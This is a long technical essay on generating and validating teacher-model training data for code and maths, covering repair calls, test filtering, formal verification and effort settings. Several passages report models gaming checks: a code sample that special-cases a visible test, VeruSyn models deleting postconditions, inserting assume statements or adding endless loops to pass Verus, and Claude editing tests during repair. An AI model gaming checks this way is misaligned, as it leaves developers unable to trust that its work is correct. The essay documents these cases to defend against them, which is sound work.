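The model trained by imitation made tool calls without stopping, and the run was stopped after a check on one case. The model trained with DPO transferred customers to a human in its first turn, which explains both its low pass rate and its low fault rate. It had become less likely to give the rejected replies without learning to give the accepted ones, which the DPO loss allows. Self-distillation cut the number of conversations with a confirmed fault from 23 to 11 but lowered the pass rate by one point. The fault counts come from separate rounds of review, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

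Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapses to training on so few fixed texts, and note that imitation had worked on their initial dataset, which was about fifty times larger. But the comparison updated all of the model's weights and trained on repairs alone. Two other studies trained low-rank adapters on repairs mixed with ordinary examples, and neither had a collapse.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, on questions it had got wrong. The targets for these questions came from templates, not a teacher. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, most of them with the model's own earlier answers as targets. Without these examples, the model scored 15.3 points lower on MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions. Its accuracy on held-out failures barely changed (84.1% against 82.8%), so someone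 who measured only repairs would have missed the drop.

In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026), Huq and Madhyastha trained a 2-billion-parameter model to play dialogue games. They took 30,000 ordinary examples and added 100 repair examples and 1,000 examples that a stronger model had judged and reweighted. The game score rose from 54.71 to 57.12, and the score on a set of ordinary benchmarks rose from 41.24 to 42.68. These are single runs, and training on only part of the ordinary examples had already scored 1.4 points higher on the games than training on all of them, so some of the gain may be chance. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the 100 repairs from that of the 1,000 judged examples. A heavier mixture of repairs and replayed examples raised the game score from 53.32 to 54.86 but lowered the benchmark score from 41.61 to 38.66.

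The company in the Python example is in a safer position than CARE was in this comparison, because most of its accepted answers come from first calls rather than repairs.

### The kind of failure in the examples

Huq and Madhyastha also reversed the usual order of a repair. They took a correct move from a successful game and had the stronger model write faulty versions of it, for example by adding an explanation or dropping a prefix. The target was always the original move, so it could not contain hindsight. The company could do the same by asking the teacher to introduce faults into an accepted function.

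Wang and colleagues also worked backwards, at a much larger scale, making 260,000 broken proofs from 39,492 correct ones. They used a program to swap a theorem or a tactic (a command that carries out a proof step) for a similar one, or had DeepSeek-V3 fill in a deleted line or ending. They kept the versions that failed to compile. The table shows the percentage of broken proofs that each model repaired in one attempt, before and after training.

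| Model | Swapped tactic | Swapped theorem | Line written by DeepSeek-V3 | Ending written by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.8 → 39.7 | 0.5 → 26.8 | 2.5 → 16.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 17.3 → 38.9 | 7.9 → 34.1 | 14.5 → 18.5 | 13.9 → 14.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 19.6 → 41.7 | 12.7 → 36.8 | 20.0 → 18.5 | 19.4 → 20.8 |

Qwen3-4B, a general model, improved on everything. The two models that already specialised in proofs improved greatly on mechanical swaps but hardly at all on errors written by a language model. Swaps made up 84% of the training data, and the 344 test proofs with model-written errors are too few for a change of a few points to be meaningful. Still, model-written errors are closer to those a student model encounters in use, so the overall gains probably overstate the practical benefit. A repair loop has an advantage here because its failures are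 real attempts, although by the teacher rather than the student.

Wang and colleagues also tried real failed attempts. They gave one prover's failed proofs to a stronger prover, which rarely produced a valid repair and usually rewrote the proof from scratch. Such a rewrite can still be a good plain pair, but it teaches little about using an error message.

### Repairs that are themselves wrong

A repair can also be a false acceptance, and Qi and Wang show how much this can matter. One of them checked 100 of the model's supposed failures by hand and found that 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. They therefore had three judging models answer each question without seeing its label, and kept only the pairs of questions on which the majority agreed with the labels. On 747 separately labelled pairs, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.4% after training on the checked failures and fell to 80.8%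 after training on unchecked ones. The losses were concentrated in negated questions about objects absent from the image, such as whether there is no toaster in it. The model trained on unchecked failures got 4.0% of these pairs right, compared with 88.0% before training. It had learned to answer from the wording, and the standard benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development did not detect this.

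In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately accepted some wrong repairs. They fine-tuned a coding agent on 5,061 records of attempts to fix 230 software issues, and weighted each record by the evidence for its patch. A record got full weight only if its patch passed the benchmark's own tests. If only their automatic verifier accepted the patch, the record got a weight of 0.6 or 0.25, so the dataset can include incorrect fixes. On 270 other issues, the number the agent fixed on its first attempt rose from 86 (31.9%) to 95 (35.2%).

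The figure was 33.7% when all records were weighted equally. That comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong repairs, because the weights also favour short attempts and attempts that explore more of the code. Mohsin and colleagues show that a dataset with some wrong repairs can still help. Qi and Wang's result suggests that errors are most dangerous when they share a pattern the student can learn.

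### Which prompts stay in the dataset

The choice of training example also affects how hard the dataset is. In the earlier case, with pass rates of 0.95 for easy specifications and 0.25 for hard ones, 100 specifications yielded 60 targets on the first call, of which only 12.5 (21%) were for hard specifications. Suppose a repair call then succeeds on 40% of the failed hard specifications and all of the failed easy ones. The dataset gains 15 hard targets and 2.5 easy ones, and the hard share rises to 35%. The 22.5 specifications that the company still discards are all hard.

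In this example, repairs supply 55% of the hard targets but only 5% of the easy ones. If the company discards every repaired answer to avoid hindsight, the hard share drops back to 21%. It would lose fewer answers by checking each repaired one against the specification alone and dropping only those that fail. Any pattern the repair call introduces, such as comments about fixes, will also appear mostly on hard specifications, so the student can learn to associate it with difficulty.

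Training only on failures skews the dataset away from what the model already does well. Before training, Qi and Wang's model answered 88.0% of negated questions about absent objects correctly, but these made up only 6.1% of the negated questions in its training data. After training, its accuracy on them fell to 65.9%, even with checked labels. Choosing failures also brought little overall benefit. The model trained on checked failures scored 92.8% on the separately labelled pairs, while a matching model trained on checked pairs drawn without regard to failure scored 92.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures also repeat, so Jiang and colleagues typically kept at most two repairs for each recurring situation in which customers keep asking for a human.

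Some prompts look hard because they are faulty. Qi and Wang's judges kept 88.7% of the pairs the model had answered correctly but only 45.6% of those it had got wrong, partly because so many of the pairs it got wrong had bad labels. For the company, the equivalent is a test that contradicts its specification. With plain retries, the company usually ends up discarding such a specification. In a repair call, however, the error message contains the result the faulty test expects, so the teacher can change a correct function to produce it. Before any repair, CARE uses an external model to find the cause of each failure and send faulty tools, policies and judgements to be fixed instead of using them for training.

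## Validating generated code

A validator may accept a wrong function if a test is missing, or reject a correct one if a test is faulty. Let $f$ be the share of wrong candidates that the validator accepts (the *false-acceptance rate*) and $t$ the share of correct candidates that it accepts. The company wants a low $f$ and a $t$ close to 1, but a stricter validator usually lowers both.

### Six checks, from parsing to proof

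The weakest check is a parser, which confirms that the text is syntactically valid Python. Parsing takes almost no compute and catches answers that break off, but it also accepts incorrect code, such as the `set` version of `dedupe` or a function that always returns 7.

Running the code also catches undefined names, missing libraries, crashes and endless loops, but a function can run cleanly and still return the wrong result. Because the code can't be trusted, the company runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no network access and with limits on time and memory. The time limit can reject correct code, because timings vary. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs in a sandbox on their training machines, and the programs' speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average.

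Tests compare the code's results with expected values, but most specifications come without tests, so the teacher often writes them too. For OpenCodeInstruct, NVIDIA's dataset of 5 million Python examples, one model wrote both the solutions and ten tests for each. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek et al., 2025) attributes the large number of perfect scores to self-consistency bias, a model's tendency to judge its own solutions correct. A teacher that overlooks "in order of first appearance" can make the same omission in the function and in its tests. Writing the tests from the code is riskier still. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that such tests may reproduce a defect instead of exposing it. Given `list(set(items))`, which doesn't reliably preserve order, the teacher might record `[1, 2, 3]` as the expected output even if the items first appeared in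 a different order.

Teacher-written tests can also be right but incomplete. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a fix to Django, a Python web framework, that should have been tested in two places. The model's test checked only one, and a wrong patch passed.

Tests from people or from another model are less likely to share the teacher's misunderstanding, but they still cover a limited number of inputs. Software researchers use the term *overfitting patch* for a fix that passes every available test but is still wrong. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), such patches inflated reported success on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, by 6.2 percentage points on average.

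Tests often miss security flaws because they don't include the inputs that trigger them. A function that pastes a user's name into a database query passes every test with ordinary names, yet an attacker can submit a name that contains database commands. The company can add hostile inputs to the tests and run a static analyser, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, but neither will find every flaw.

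A second implementation lets the company test many inputs without knowing the right outputs in advance. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, kept a generated input only if three independent reference solutions gave the same output for it. This method misses errors that the implementations share, which are more likely when one model writes both. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote an Excel formula for each question and then a separate Python solution, and the results matched about half the time. A mismatch doesn't show which version is wrong, and they may both be right. For example, Excel counts positions from 1 and Python from 0, so McKenna and colleagues needed rules for deciding when two results were equal.

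The strongest check is a formal proof, which covers every permitted input. Someone writes a specification of the function in logical notation, and a verifier checks the proof that the code meets it. The proof guarantees only what is in the specification. Suppose the specification for `dedupe` requires that the output has no repeats and contains only items from the input. A function that always returns an empty list meets it. Adding that every input item must appear in the output rules out this function but still allows the `set` version, because the order is unspecified. The proof also doesn't cover security properties left out of the specification.

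### Wrong answers among the accepted ones

Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct. Out of $N$ candidates, the validator accepts $ptN$ correct ones and $(1-p)fN$ wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

$$w = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}.$$

With the same tests ($f = 0.1$ and $t = 0.95$), $w$ is 4.3% when 70% of candidates are correct and 19.7% when 30% are. To bring $w$ back to 4.3% on the set with 30% correct, the company would have to cut $f$ from 10% to 1.8%.

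Dividing wrong accepted answers by correct ones separates the causes:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{f}{t}.$$

The first factor depends on the teacher and the prompts, and the second depends mostly on the validator. A low $t$ raises $w$ only modestly. At $p = 0.3$, lowering $t$ from 0.95 to 0.8 raises $w$ from 19.7% to 22.6%. The main drawback of a low $t$ is that the company throws away more correct answers.

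Many papers report a "false-positive rate" that is really $w$. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), for instance, a review rejected 4 (1.85%) of 216 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. That figure depends on the models as well as the tests, so a company with a weaker teacher shouldn't expect the same rate from equally good tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured $w$ for models of different strength. They sampled at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them against a much larger test suite. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted solutions failed the larger suite, mainly on tasks with poor original tests. Retrying doesn't fix this, because it leaves the distribution of accepted answers for each prompt unchanged. For some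 weak models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) does report that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, which means a higher $f$. But a strong model also has a higher $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, only 2.3% of accepted answers are wrong.

### Why repaired code can be less reliable

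Later calls go mostly to hard specifications, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the company retries every rejected specification, and the teacher is right 90% of the time on half of the specifications and 20% on the rest, with $f = 0.1$ and $t = 0.95$ throughout.

| Call | Hard specifications among those tried | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.9% |
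| 2 | 84% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 26.8% |

Repair calls also go to specifications on which the teacher has already failed, so the same selection applies to them. They do better only if the error message raises the chance of a correct answer enough to offset this.

The table is also relevant to the retry limit. If a wrong target does $c$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, a call is worth making only while $w < 1/(1+c)$. At $c = 4$ the threshold is 20%. The second call is just under it and the third is over, so the third isn't worth making even if calls are free. Weighing harm against benefit in this way, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts on HumanEval was often below ten. Nobody has established the right value of $c$ for training data.

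A repair call can also raise $f$. Without an error message, a wrong answer passes only if its mistake happens to fall outside the tests. Once the message has revealed that `[3, 1, 3, 2]` must give `[3, 1, 2]`, the teacher could write this:

```python
def dedupe(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 3, 2]:
        return [3, 1, 2]
    return list(set(items))
```

The function passes all three tests and still loses the order of other lists.

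Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often patches that pass generated tests fail hidden ones, using 449 issues from real Python projects. A repair system wrote a patch for each issue, and a test generator using the same model wrote a test. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one for up to 15 rounds. The developers' own tests, which stayed hidden, were then used to check whether the issue was fixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test without revision, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Another 22 passed the generated test only after repair, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33.0% and 59.1%.

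In one issue, Django displayed JSON data as a Python dictionary. The generated test checked only one small dictionary, and the repaired patch passed it by converting the data to JSON. When the data couldn't be converted, the patch displayed an empty value, but the hidden tests required the original data.

Difficulty may explain more of the gap than seeing the test does. When Ahmed and colleagues told the model only whether it had passed, 8 of 14 repaired patches from Claude and 11 of 16 from GPT-4o still failed the hidden tests. Hiding the visible test therefore had no clear benefit, although the samples are too small to separate the effects of difficulty and seeing the test. Both models are also much less capable than those of 2026.

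The quality of the visible test mattered more. When Ahmed and colleagues showed Claude the developers' tests instead, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed them (5.8%) broke existing behaviour.

The company can include some failing tests in the repair call and hold back others for the final check. The special-cased function above would fail a hidden test on `[5, 2, 5, 4]`. If the company also records which call produced each target, it can check samples of first answers and repairs by hand and estimate $w$ separately for each.

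### Students trained on passing and failing code

Experiments have given mixed results on filtering by tests, which should help if wrong answers harm the student. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tried it on NVIDIA's collection of DeepSeek-R1 solutions to competition problems. The paper trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on all the examples that came with tests, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed every test. *OpenCodeInstruct* includes a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and samples of equal size.

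| Dataset and benchmark | Examples used | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenCodeReasoning*, LiveCodeBench | All | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| | Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| | Failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3 |
| *OpenCodeInstruct*, HumanEval | Chosen at random | 500,000 | 82.9 |
| | Failed every test | 500,000 | 80.0 |
| | Passed every test | 500,000 | 83.1 |
| | Top score from a judging model | 500,000 | 84.8 |

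In the first experiment, the student trained on failing programs beat the one trained on passing programs by 5.3 points. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues attribute this to the failing programs having come from harder questions. The student trained on the unfiltered set did best, but that set was also about three times as large. On CodeContests, a second benchmark, the student trained on failing programs led by only 0.2 points.

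Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long reasoning traces may also matter. A trace can contain many sound steps even if the final program is wrong, and the student trains on all of them. Targets that contain only a short function wouldn't have this benefit. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, where the training examples were much shorter, training on failing programs gave worse results than training on randomly chosen ones.

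In that second experiment, choosing examples that passed every test improved on random selection by only 0.2 points on HumanEval, less than one problem out of 164. *OpenCodeInstruct* attributes this to a loss of diversity. The filter removed whole questions, including some with correct solutions and bad tests. Selection by a judging model worked better, even though the same model had written the solutions. The examples it scored highest passed 77.4% of their tests on average, so it kept some that the test filter would have dropped. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that judges with shared blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to get through.

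*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by using only problems for which the teacher had produced both a solution that passed and one that failed. It trained one student on the better solutions, which passed 85% of their tests on average, and another on the worse ones, which passed 5%. The first student scored 3 points higher across several benchmarks, so correctness helps when the problems stay the same. But the comparison leaves out problems that the teacher could never solve, the ones a test filter removes entirely.

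The Excel study also found that validation helped. A 14-billion-parameter student correctly answered 46.95% of questions about Wikipedia tables before training and 52.11% after training on 6,440 examples whose formulas had only been shown to run. With the same number of examples checked against Python, it reached 54.93%. McKenna and colleagues didn't hold the questions fixed across the two training sets, so part of the gain could come from differences in which questions passed the check.

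### What strict filtering removes

Gureja and colleagues also asked junior and senior programmers to review 300 Python examples, of which 200 had passed the teacher's tests and 100 had failed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Between the teacher's tests and the experts' tests, kappa was 0.07. Between the juniors' and the seniors' tests it was 0.77.

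The programmers judged 53.6% of the teacher's tests correct but incomplete and only 21% correct and complete. Incomplete tests raise $f$. But 49% of the examples that failed the teacher's tests passed the junior programmers' tests, which suggests that $t$ is far below the 0.95 assumed above. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the teacher's tests from the problem description alone, the simplest of the study's three methods, so a teacher can write better tests than these.

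Faulty tests remove hard problems more often than easy ones. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting correct code on an easy problem and a 25% chance on a hard one, independently of the other tests. With one test, the chance $t$ that correct code is accepted is 95% for easy problems and 75% for hard ones. If the code has to pass four tests, $t$ falls to $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ for easy problems and $0.75^4 \approx 32\%$ for hard ones.

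Gureja and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets of equal size that differed in how many tests each solution had to pass, from one to four. Going from one test to two raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. Each added test also removed a larger share of the problems that another model had rated hard. In a separate experiment, they accepted solutions that passed 60% of their tests and varied the mix of problems. Students trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than students trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems.

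Accepting solutions that pass most of their tests is one way to keep hard problems. In the example above, requiring three of four tests raises $t$ for hard problems from 32% to 74%. It also raises $f$. The `set` version of `dedupe` passes two of its three tests, so a 60% threshold would accept it. Gureja and colleagues found that lowering the threshold to 70% lowered the score on LBPP, a difficult coding benchmark, by half a point with the simplest tests, but raised it by a point with tests written to cover edge cases.

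Improving the tests was safer. At a 100% threshold, tests aimed at edge cases raised the average score by 3 points over the simplest tests. Tests designed so that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another point.

Strict tests also reduce the variety of solutions. If a specification allows any order, a test that accepts only `[3, 1, 2]` rejects correct functions that return the items in another order. Gureja and colleagues tried to limit this by having several models write the tests. Scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java but fell by 1 point in Python.

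The company can keep hard specifications without accepting more wrong code if it filters within each specification. It draws several candidates for each one, keeps the best that passes, and sets the share of hard specifications in advance. When no candidate passes, someone can check the tests before the company discards the specification. When Chambon and colleagues added tests to competition problems, a new failure could likewise mean a bad test, a mislabelled solution or an unsuitable problem. They kept 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

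### Proofs that pass without proving the result

A formal verifier doesn't remove the need for these precautions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that produced 6.9 million Rust programs verified with a tool called Verus. A programmer states what a function may assume about its input (its *preconditions*) and what must hold when it finishes (its *postconditions*), then adds hints that help Verus complete the proof. The models that wrote programs for VeruSyn got "verified" results in three ways without proving what the specification required.

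In VeruSyn, the most common way for the model to pass verification without a valid proof was to change the specification. In one example, the model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so the property it had to prove became something the function could assume. VeruSyn now parses the program before and after the model adds the proof, computes a fingerprint of each function's specification, and rejects the proof if any fingerprint has changed.

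A second method was to assume the result. One function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. Just before the function returned "true", the model inserted an `assume` statement that they all were, which Verus accepted without proof. The filter rejects any `assume` statement that was not in the original program.

The third was an endless loop placed before the function's return value. Code after the loop never runs, so Verus accepted any claim about the result as proved. A newer version of Verus prevents this by requiring evidence that every loop ends.

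The VeruSyn paper states that without these filters training becomes "very ineffective" and the model cheats more and more in its proofs. It shows examples of the cheating, but its ablation studies vary the data's composition and size, the number of samples and the teacher, not the filters. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reused the dataset in *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* and call the filtering essential, but they cite the VeruSyn paper for this and did not test it. The claim is still plausible because VeruSyn trained its second-round generator on programs from the first round. Without the filters, any trick the verifier accepted would have become a training target and grown more likely in the next round.

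The specification filter compares a program with its own original version. In part of VeruSyn's pipeline, a model also writes the specification, and one too weak to be useful passes the filter unchanged. Someone still has to check whether the specified property is worth proving.

Ordinary tests need the same protection if the teacher can edit files. Ahmed and colleagues allowed the model to change the test, and 4 of Claude's 22 successful repairs did so. The company can prevent this by running every candidate against a clean copy of the tests that the teacher can't modify.

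## The teacher's effort setting

Better tests help the company choose among the teacher's answers, and having the teacher reason more can improve the answers themselves. Many reasoning models have an *effort setting* that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The company picks a value for each call, typically low, medium or high.

Developers use the effort setting to get more answers that pass validation, to get a particular kind of reasoning trace for the student to imitate, or to train a student with effort modes of its own. The right setting for one purpose can be wrong for another. High effort usually produces more correct functions, but a student trained on the traces may learn to reason at length before it writes something as simple as `dedupe`.

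### What the setting changes

The teacher's weights are the same at every setting, and the setting is just another input. Write $m$ for the setting, $z$ for the reasoning trace and $a$ for the final answer. One call then draws from

$$q(z, a \mid s, m) = q(z \mid s, m)\; q(a \mid s, z, m).$$

A higher setting makes long traces more likely, so the teacher usually does more reasoning before it answers. It also makes the call slower and more expensive. Suppose the teacher writes a 200-token trace at low effort and a 4,000-token trace at high effort, each followed by a 50-token function. The high-effort call produces about 16 times as many tokens, and at 50 tokens per second it takes 81 seconds instead of 5. The delay doesn't matter to the company if it generates its data overnight, but users will have to wait for a student that imitates the long traces.

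The setting doesn't fix the length of a trace, though some models have a separate *budget control* that cuts the trace off after a chosen number of tokens. High effort doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the company still needs its validator. The names of the levels also mean different things for different models. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a "medium-effort" mode that NVIDIA trained on output from the low-effort mode of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The company should check the provider's current documentation for what each level does and which one is the default, and store the setting with every target, next to the teacher's name and version.

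### When the provider hides the trace

As Lambert noted, closed APIs stopped returning the full reasoning trace. The company can then use only the answer as a target, and the student trains towards

$$q(a \mid s, m) = \sum_{z} q(z \mid s, m)\; q(a \mid s, z, m),$$

which averages over working that the student never sees. The effort setting still affects which answers the company gets. If the provider charges for hidden tokens, the company also pays for reasoning it can't train on.

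The loss is small for `dedupe`, because the function contains everything the student needs to learn. It is much larger for a competition problem whose answer is a single number. The teacher may have needed thousands of tokens to find that number, and the student would have to produce it immediately.

Fine-tuning can also make a student that already reasons stop doing so. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA removed the reasoning traces from a random 3% of an earlier model's fine-tuning samples to teach it a mode without reasoning. If a company fine-tunes a reasoning student on bare answers and nothing in the prompt marks them as a special mode, the student learns to skip reasoning on every prompt.

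The company can ask the teacher to explain its answer in the visible text, or use a summary of the trace if the provider offers one. Both can be useful targets. But the teacher writes an explanation for a reader, usually after it has reached the answer, so the explanation may leave out false starts and checks. Hidden traces also make validation harder. If the teacher wrote a special case to pass a test it had predicted, the trace might show this when the function doesn't.

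### Effort and the acceptance rate

The largest set of published counts comes from *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 7.5 million solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high effort modes. In each mode, it attempted every problem eight times with a Python tool and eight times without. A judging model compared each final answer with a reference answer, and Du and colleagues kept the solutions that matched.

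About 85,000 of the problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, so each combination of mode and tool had about 680,000 attempts. Another 262,000 problems came from two Stack Exchange sites. Dividing the number of solutions kept by the number of attempts gives these shares:

| Problems | Python tool | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
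| Competition | No | 28% | 52% | 64% |
| Competition | Yes | 40% | 59% | 69% |
| Stack Exchange | No | 30% | 43% | 52% |
| Stack Exchange | Yes | 34% | 45% | 53% |

Without Python, 191,000 low-effort solutions to the competition problems survived, compared with 354,000 at medium effort and 438,000 at high effort. Python helped most at low effort, probably because running code replaces some of the calculation that a longer trace would contain.

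Two steps in building the dataset make low effort look worse than it is. Du and colleagues wanted hard problems, so they dropped any problem that the teacher solved in more than 80% (at least 13) of its 16 low-effort attempts. This cut the competition set from about 175,000 problems to 85,000.

The success rates put a limit on this bias. With both tool conditions combined, the teacher's success rate on the remaining competition problems was 34% at low effort and 66% at high effort, so high effort produced almost twice as many accepted solutions. Adding the dropped problems back raises the low-effort rate to at least 58% and the high-effort rate to at most 84%, the rate if high effort solved every dropped problem on every attempt. On the full set, high effort would therefore produce at most 1.4 times as many solutions as low effort.

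The reference answers also favoured high effort. If the forum had no answer to a problem, Du and colleagues used the majority vote of 16 high-effort solutions. They also replaced a forum answer with the vote if none of the 16 agreed with it. If the forum has no answer, and nine of the solutions give 12 while seven give 15, the reference becomes 12. If the true answer is 15, the dataset then keeps nine wrong high-effort solutions and rejects every correct solution in all three modes. Du and colleagues inspected cases in which they had replaced a forum answer and found that the original was typically noisy or incomplete, so the votes probably improved the references overall. But these references can't provide an independent comparison of the modes.

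The counts support the claim that more effort gets more answers accepted, but they don't show how large a gain the company should expect on its own specifications. To estimate that, the company needs a pilot in which the teacher attempts the same specifications at each setting, with tests that don't come from the teacher at any one setting. Du and colleagues' filter also suggests using low effort first to find out which prompts are easy, before spending more tokens on longer reasoning.

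### Low effort first, high effort for the failures

A higher acceptance rate can still be a bad buy. Suppose a low-effort call costs $c_L$ and passes with probability $\rho_L$ on a given specification, while a high-effort call costs $c_H$ and passes with probability $\rho_H$. The expected cost of an accepted target is $c_L/\rho_L$ with low-effort retries and $c_H/\rho_H$ with high-effort ones. High effort is therefore cheaper only if

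$$\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_L} > \frac{c_H}{c_L}.$$

On competition problems without the tool, high effort solves 64% and low effort solves 28%. At those rates, high effort is worth paying for only if a call costs less than 2.3 times as much as a low-effort call. Because $\rho_H$ can't exceed 1, a high-effort call at four times the price can't be the cheaper option for any specification that low effort solves more than a quarter of the time.

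This suggests starting every specification at low effort and raising the effort only for those that fail. The table compares this design with the alternatives for 100 specifications, counting four units for each high-effort call and one for each low-effort call. Half the specifications are easy and pass 95% of the time at either setting. The hard half pass 60% of the time at high effort. At low effort, they pass 10% of the time in one case and 25% in the other.

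| Procedure | Hard at 10%: targets | Cost | Hard at 25%: targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low-effort call | 52.5 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |
| One high-effort call | 77.5 | 400 | 77.5 | 400 |
| Low effort, then one high-effort call for failures | 81.9 | 290 | 84.9 | 260 |
| Up to six low-effort calls | 73.4 | 287 | 91.1 | 217 |

In both cases, starting at low effort is better than sending everything at high effort, because the easy specifications don't need the extra reasoning. Whether to raise the setting after a failure depends on how often the hard specifications pass at low effort. If they pass 10% of the time, another low-effort call yields 0.10 targets per unit and a high-effort call yields 0.15, so the company should raise the setting. If they pass 25% of the time, the low-effort call yields 0.25, so the company should keep retrying at low effort. Since repeated failures leave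 mostly hard specifications, a sensible procedure is to retry at low effort until a high-effort call would yield more per unit, and then switch.

The example treats every call as a plain retry. If the high-effort call is a repair call, the error message may raise its success rate, but the company cannot tell whether the message or the extra reasoning helped. It could separate the two effects by retrying a random sample of the failures at high effort without the message.

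Repair calls are also a problem when a company trains on the teacher's traces, because those traces will discuss hindsight information. Editing those passages out may leave gaps in the reasoning. A company that trains on traces should therefore send the original prompt again at high effort. If it trains only on answers, it can use the repair call with the hindsight checks described earlier.

The design also produces mostly short traces for easy specifications and long traces for hard ones, which may teach the student to spend more effort on harder work. But if the company labels the traces by effort, the "low" label will appear mostly on easy specifications, and the training data will contain few examples of a quick attempt at a hard one.

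### Which traces suit the student

The company also needs to know whether a student learns more from high-effort traces than from low-effort ones. A clean experiment would use prompts that the teacher answered correctly at every setting, give each student the same number of examples per prompt, and vary only the effort setting. None of the studies in this section ran this experiment.

Du and colleagues ran a similar comparison but varied the teacher instead. They took 50,000 competition problems with solutions in both Nemotron-Math and an updated version of OpenMathReasoning, an earlier dataset whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. They used the same number of solutions per problem from each dataset, which gave 264,000 examples per dataset. The student was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 Harvard–MIT tournaments,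 it scored 63.2% after training on high-effort gpt-oss traces, 49.3% after training on the DeepSeek traces, and 55.7% after training on half of each. So the source of the traces can matter a great deal even when the problems are the same and the final answers have passed a check. Applying the same method to the three modes of gpt-oss would answer the question about effort.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers, both versions of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning. One was also trained with a penalty on long answers. The two were almost equally accurate on ten mathematics benchmarks, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the penalised teacher's answers averaged 4,356 tokens, compared with 5,036 for the other teacher.

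The teachers did not write targets in this experiment. The student, Qwen3-4B, wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the above-average ones more likely. The teacher's probabilities determined how strongly training reinforced each token of those answers. For token $y_j$ of a student answer, let

$$r_j = \frac{q(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})}{p_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})}.$$

The method clips $r_j$ to between 1/3 and 3, then divides it by the geometric mean of the clipped ratios over the whole answer. Tokens with a higher probability under the teacher than under the student therefore get more weight relative to the rest. The method does not reweight answers with below-average rewards.

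The student's average score rose from 46.33% to 58.96% with the ordinary teacher but only to 56.88% with the concise one. Reinforcement learning with no teacher reached 57.40%, so the concise teacher seems to have been slightly worse than no teacher. The gap between the two students doesn't come from the concise teacher being worse at the problems where its student fell behind. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, the concise teacher scored 2.6 points higher than the ordinary one, but its student scored 4.3 points lower than the ordinary teacher's student.

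Wang and colleagues suggest that the concise teacher favoured tokens that cut the reasoning short, and that the smaller student still needed the missing steps. The explanation fits the results, but the evidence is one comparison with one student. That comparison also doesn't test an effort setting. A length penalty changes the teacher's weights, whereas a low-effort call changes only the input. A student that imitates whole traces also receives a different training signal from the student in this comparison.

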